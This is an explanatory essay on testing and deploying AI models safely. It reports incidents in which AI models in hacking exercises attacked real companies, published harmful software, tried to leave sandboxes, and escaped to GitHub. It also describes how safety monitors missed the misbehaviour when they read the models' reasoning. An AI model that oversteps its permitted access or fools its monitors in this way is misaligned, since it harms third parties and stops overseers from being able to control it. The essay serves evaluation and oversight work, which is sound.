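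In each case, Claude was attacking a made-up company as an exercise. It had been told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

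So testing can itself cause harm, particularly when testers have removed a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had overlooked evaluations in its earlier security work, especially those run by outside partners, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

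Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, and monitor runs so that they can stop any that stray. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that no access exists may be false. For the file assistant, the equivalent precaution is to use a disposable computer, with no connection to anyone's real files, for tests that invite destructive behaviour.

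Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted area. When Anthropic simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The situation was rare, but a labelled set with just ten such cases would very probably have revealed the problem.

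The 82% isn't a rate for real exercises, because an auditor agent was actively trying to provoke the model, and the model was correct when it concluded that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

Alignment tests had weakly hinted at the problem earlier. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on the tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people preferred a version whose worst fault the tests could barely detect.

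### Searching old records

The July review missed a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, months before the other three. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. In the missed incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to abandon the exercise. A fault in the test software kept the model running, and it eventually broke into somebody else's system.

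Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. The July search shows why the size of a search can mislead. If the records of one group of runs never reach the judge, a clean result on 141,000 other runs is no evidence about that group, however sensitive the judge is.

A judge can also misread the right record. When Anthropic tested an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. In the research model's run, however, the monitor flagged nothing unless it could read the reasoning, in which the model had acknowledged the harm. A judge of the file assistant should therefore probably read each suspicious log twice, once with the assistant's explanations and once without.

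Anthropic had the right records of the incidents but still changed its interpretation of them. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each output from the incident in isolation, they labelled 79% as evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The diagnosis affects what the developer should test next. If a false instruction was the only cause, correcting it might be enough, but a test for biased reasoning has to vary the evidence and check whether the model stops.

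METR's involvement helped before its investigation started, because preparing records for an outsider exposed the gap in the company's own search. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers, for safety reviews, the same access to internal systems as employees. This should make it easier for them to search records that the company hasn't thought to check.

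### Turning an incident into a test case

After an incident like the one in which Claude Code followed links out of a test folder, the developer should first save the log and a copy of the folder as it was before the cleanup. They can then rebuild the folder on a disposable machine, with a few of its links pointed at dummy files, and fail any run in which a dummy file disappears. If the model that caused the incident never fails this test, the reconstruction has probably left out something important. The developer should also confirm that a careful assistant can finish the cleanup and pass.

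The developer should add related cases, such as network drives, to guard against more than an exact repeat of the failure. It should keep some of these cases out of training to check whether a repair has fixed the underlying weakness.

OpenAI built tests of this kind from its long-running model's failures, and reports that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. The evidence for this is weak, because OpenAI gives no figures and changed the model's training and monitoring at around the same time.

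Anthropic's results show how much depends on which incident a test copies. One of its simulations reproduces the impossible hacking exercise. Another gives models coding tasks that they can't finish without crossing the boundary of a sandbox, and a third imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
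|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The Hugging Face simulation can detect the behaviour it was built for. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Yet a developer using only this test would have cleared Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of Anthropic's own incidents. Opus 4.7's results also suggest that these scores are a poor predictor of incidents. It attacked a real company in four separate runs, but did severe harm in the simulated exercise less often than either of the newer models.

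A test set built from past incidents best covers the kinds of failure that have already happened, and is less useful for a model that can do things its predecessors couldn't. The escape to GitHub became possible only once a model was persistent enough to find a way out, so no earlier incident could have provided a test case for it.

### What 1% of traffic can reveal

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its developer sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to a new model. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will turn up about once a day on average, and one that occurs in one in 10 million will turn up about once every 100 days.

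| Failure rate | Average wait at 1% of traffic | Failures after full release |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 day | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 days | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 days | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.7 years | 1 every 10 days |

If the developer waits 30 days, the model will have 3 million conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 74% chance of not appearing among them, but it would happen about once a day at full release. If no failure appears in those 30 days, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, which still allows ten failures a day at full release. Lowering that bound to one in 10 million would take 300 days without a failure, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

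All these figures assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches each failure with probability $s$, there will be $1/s$ failures on average, up to and including the first one detected. If $s$ is 50%, that average is two, whether the model has 1% of the traffic or all of it. A small stage spreads the failures over a longer period, so fewer of them happen while the developer is working out what to do.

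That can be a large benefit. OpenAI finished rolling back its GPT-4o update about four days after the rollout ended. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, four days at full traffic would mean 400 failures, compared with four at 1% of traffic. The benefit disappears if monitoring can't detect the failure, as with GPT-4o's flattery in the A/B test, because the developer then has no reason to stop before full release.

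The first 1% of users also has to resemble the other 99%. If the first users of the file assistant are volunteers with tidy laptops, the developer could see a thousand days without a failure and still not know what happens in an accounts department whose folders are full of links. Choosing users at random helps, but one person's conversations tend to be alike, so the number of people matters as well as the number of conversations. As the developer adds users, it can also add new types of user and computer, leaving the riskiest settings until last.

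### Failures too severe to allow once

OpenAI concludes that limiting and monitoring the use of its long-running model allowed it to find the failures, pause access, build new tests and repair the model before expanding access. It also argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers have to learn some things while a model is in use. Its experience at least partly supports this, since its existing tests hadn't captured these failures.

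Learning from a failure requires the failure to happen, and OpenAI accepts in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment that some failures are too consequential to risk in deployment. Even when use is limited, the effects can spread. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's submission to GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. That did little harm, but if a model had published somebody's medical records, the company couldn't have taken them back either.

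One reply is that limited use often reveals milder versions of a severe failure first, and Anthropic's experience partly supports this. It had described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, and it doesn't consider its incidents a new kind of misalignment. But the milder cases hadn't led it to expect that a model would spend hours attacking real systems. Such cases are most useful when a developer asks what the same behaviour would lead to if the model had more time and wider permissions.

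The objection seems decisive for failures that nobody could undo. If the file assistant can destroy a company's only database, giving it 1% of the work just delays the first disaster. The developer should withhold that permission or look for the failure on a copy. The argument for limited use is much stronger when people can notice and reverse the failure. With a backup that the assistant can't reach, the owner of a wiped home directory may lose an hour, and the developer gets a test case that they would probably never have invented.

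Anthropic combined the two approaches with Mythos Preview. It released the model only to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking ability, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

OpenAI's account describes three sources of evidence about alignment, each of which covers some of the others' gaps. Fixed tests track known failures from one model to the next. These failures currently include getting around restrictions, misleading users, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are the best way to compare models, but models may recognise them as tests.

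Observed use covers a much wider range of tasks. During training, OpenAI tracks how often monitors flag misbehaviour, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also studies the work models do for its staff. But the researchers' work may not resemble other people's, and monitors miss some misbehaviour. Safeguards that block a dangerous action also prevent OpenAI from seeing what the model would have done next.

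For failures too rare or too harmful to wait for, OpenAI relies on adversarial search by auditor agents.

OpenAI says it weighs all this together with controlled experiments, but gives no formula. It may be unreasonable to expect one, because the results measure different things. Suppose the file assistant passes 1,000 fixed cases, deletes nothing important in a month of limited use, and wipes a home directory on an auditor's 400th attempt. Averaging these results would be meaningless. The developer has to find out whether the auditor's situation could arise in real use and whether the fixed cases or the month of use included anything like it. If neither did, the clean results are no reason to dismiss the failure.

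A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that applies to a given context, which has to be specific. For the file assistant, the context might be personal computers with automatic backups, no access to shared servers, and at most 100,000 tasks a day.

The argument might then start from 300,000 test tasks without a bad deletion, which support an upper limit of one bad deletion per 100,000 tasks, or about one a day. If the backup fails to restore the files one time in 100, people would permanently lose files at most about once every 100 days on average. The developer can then ask whether that rate is acceptable, which is more useful than asking whether the assistant passed its tests.

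Every step in this calculation depends on an assumption that the test results don't establish by themselves. The test tasks have to resemble real ones, the judge has to recognise bad deletions, and the backup has to be out of the assistant's reach. A safety case has to give evidence for each assumption and explain what happens if it is false.

It should also specify in advance which events would halt the release, who has the authority to halt it, and which changes would invalidate the argument. Connecting the assistant to a shared server would invalidate it. So would a new model, since OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.
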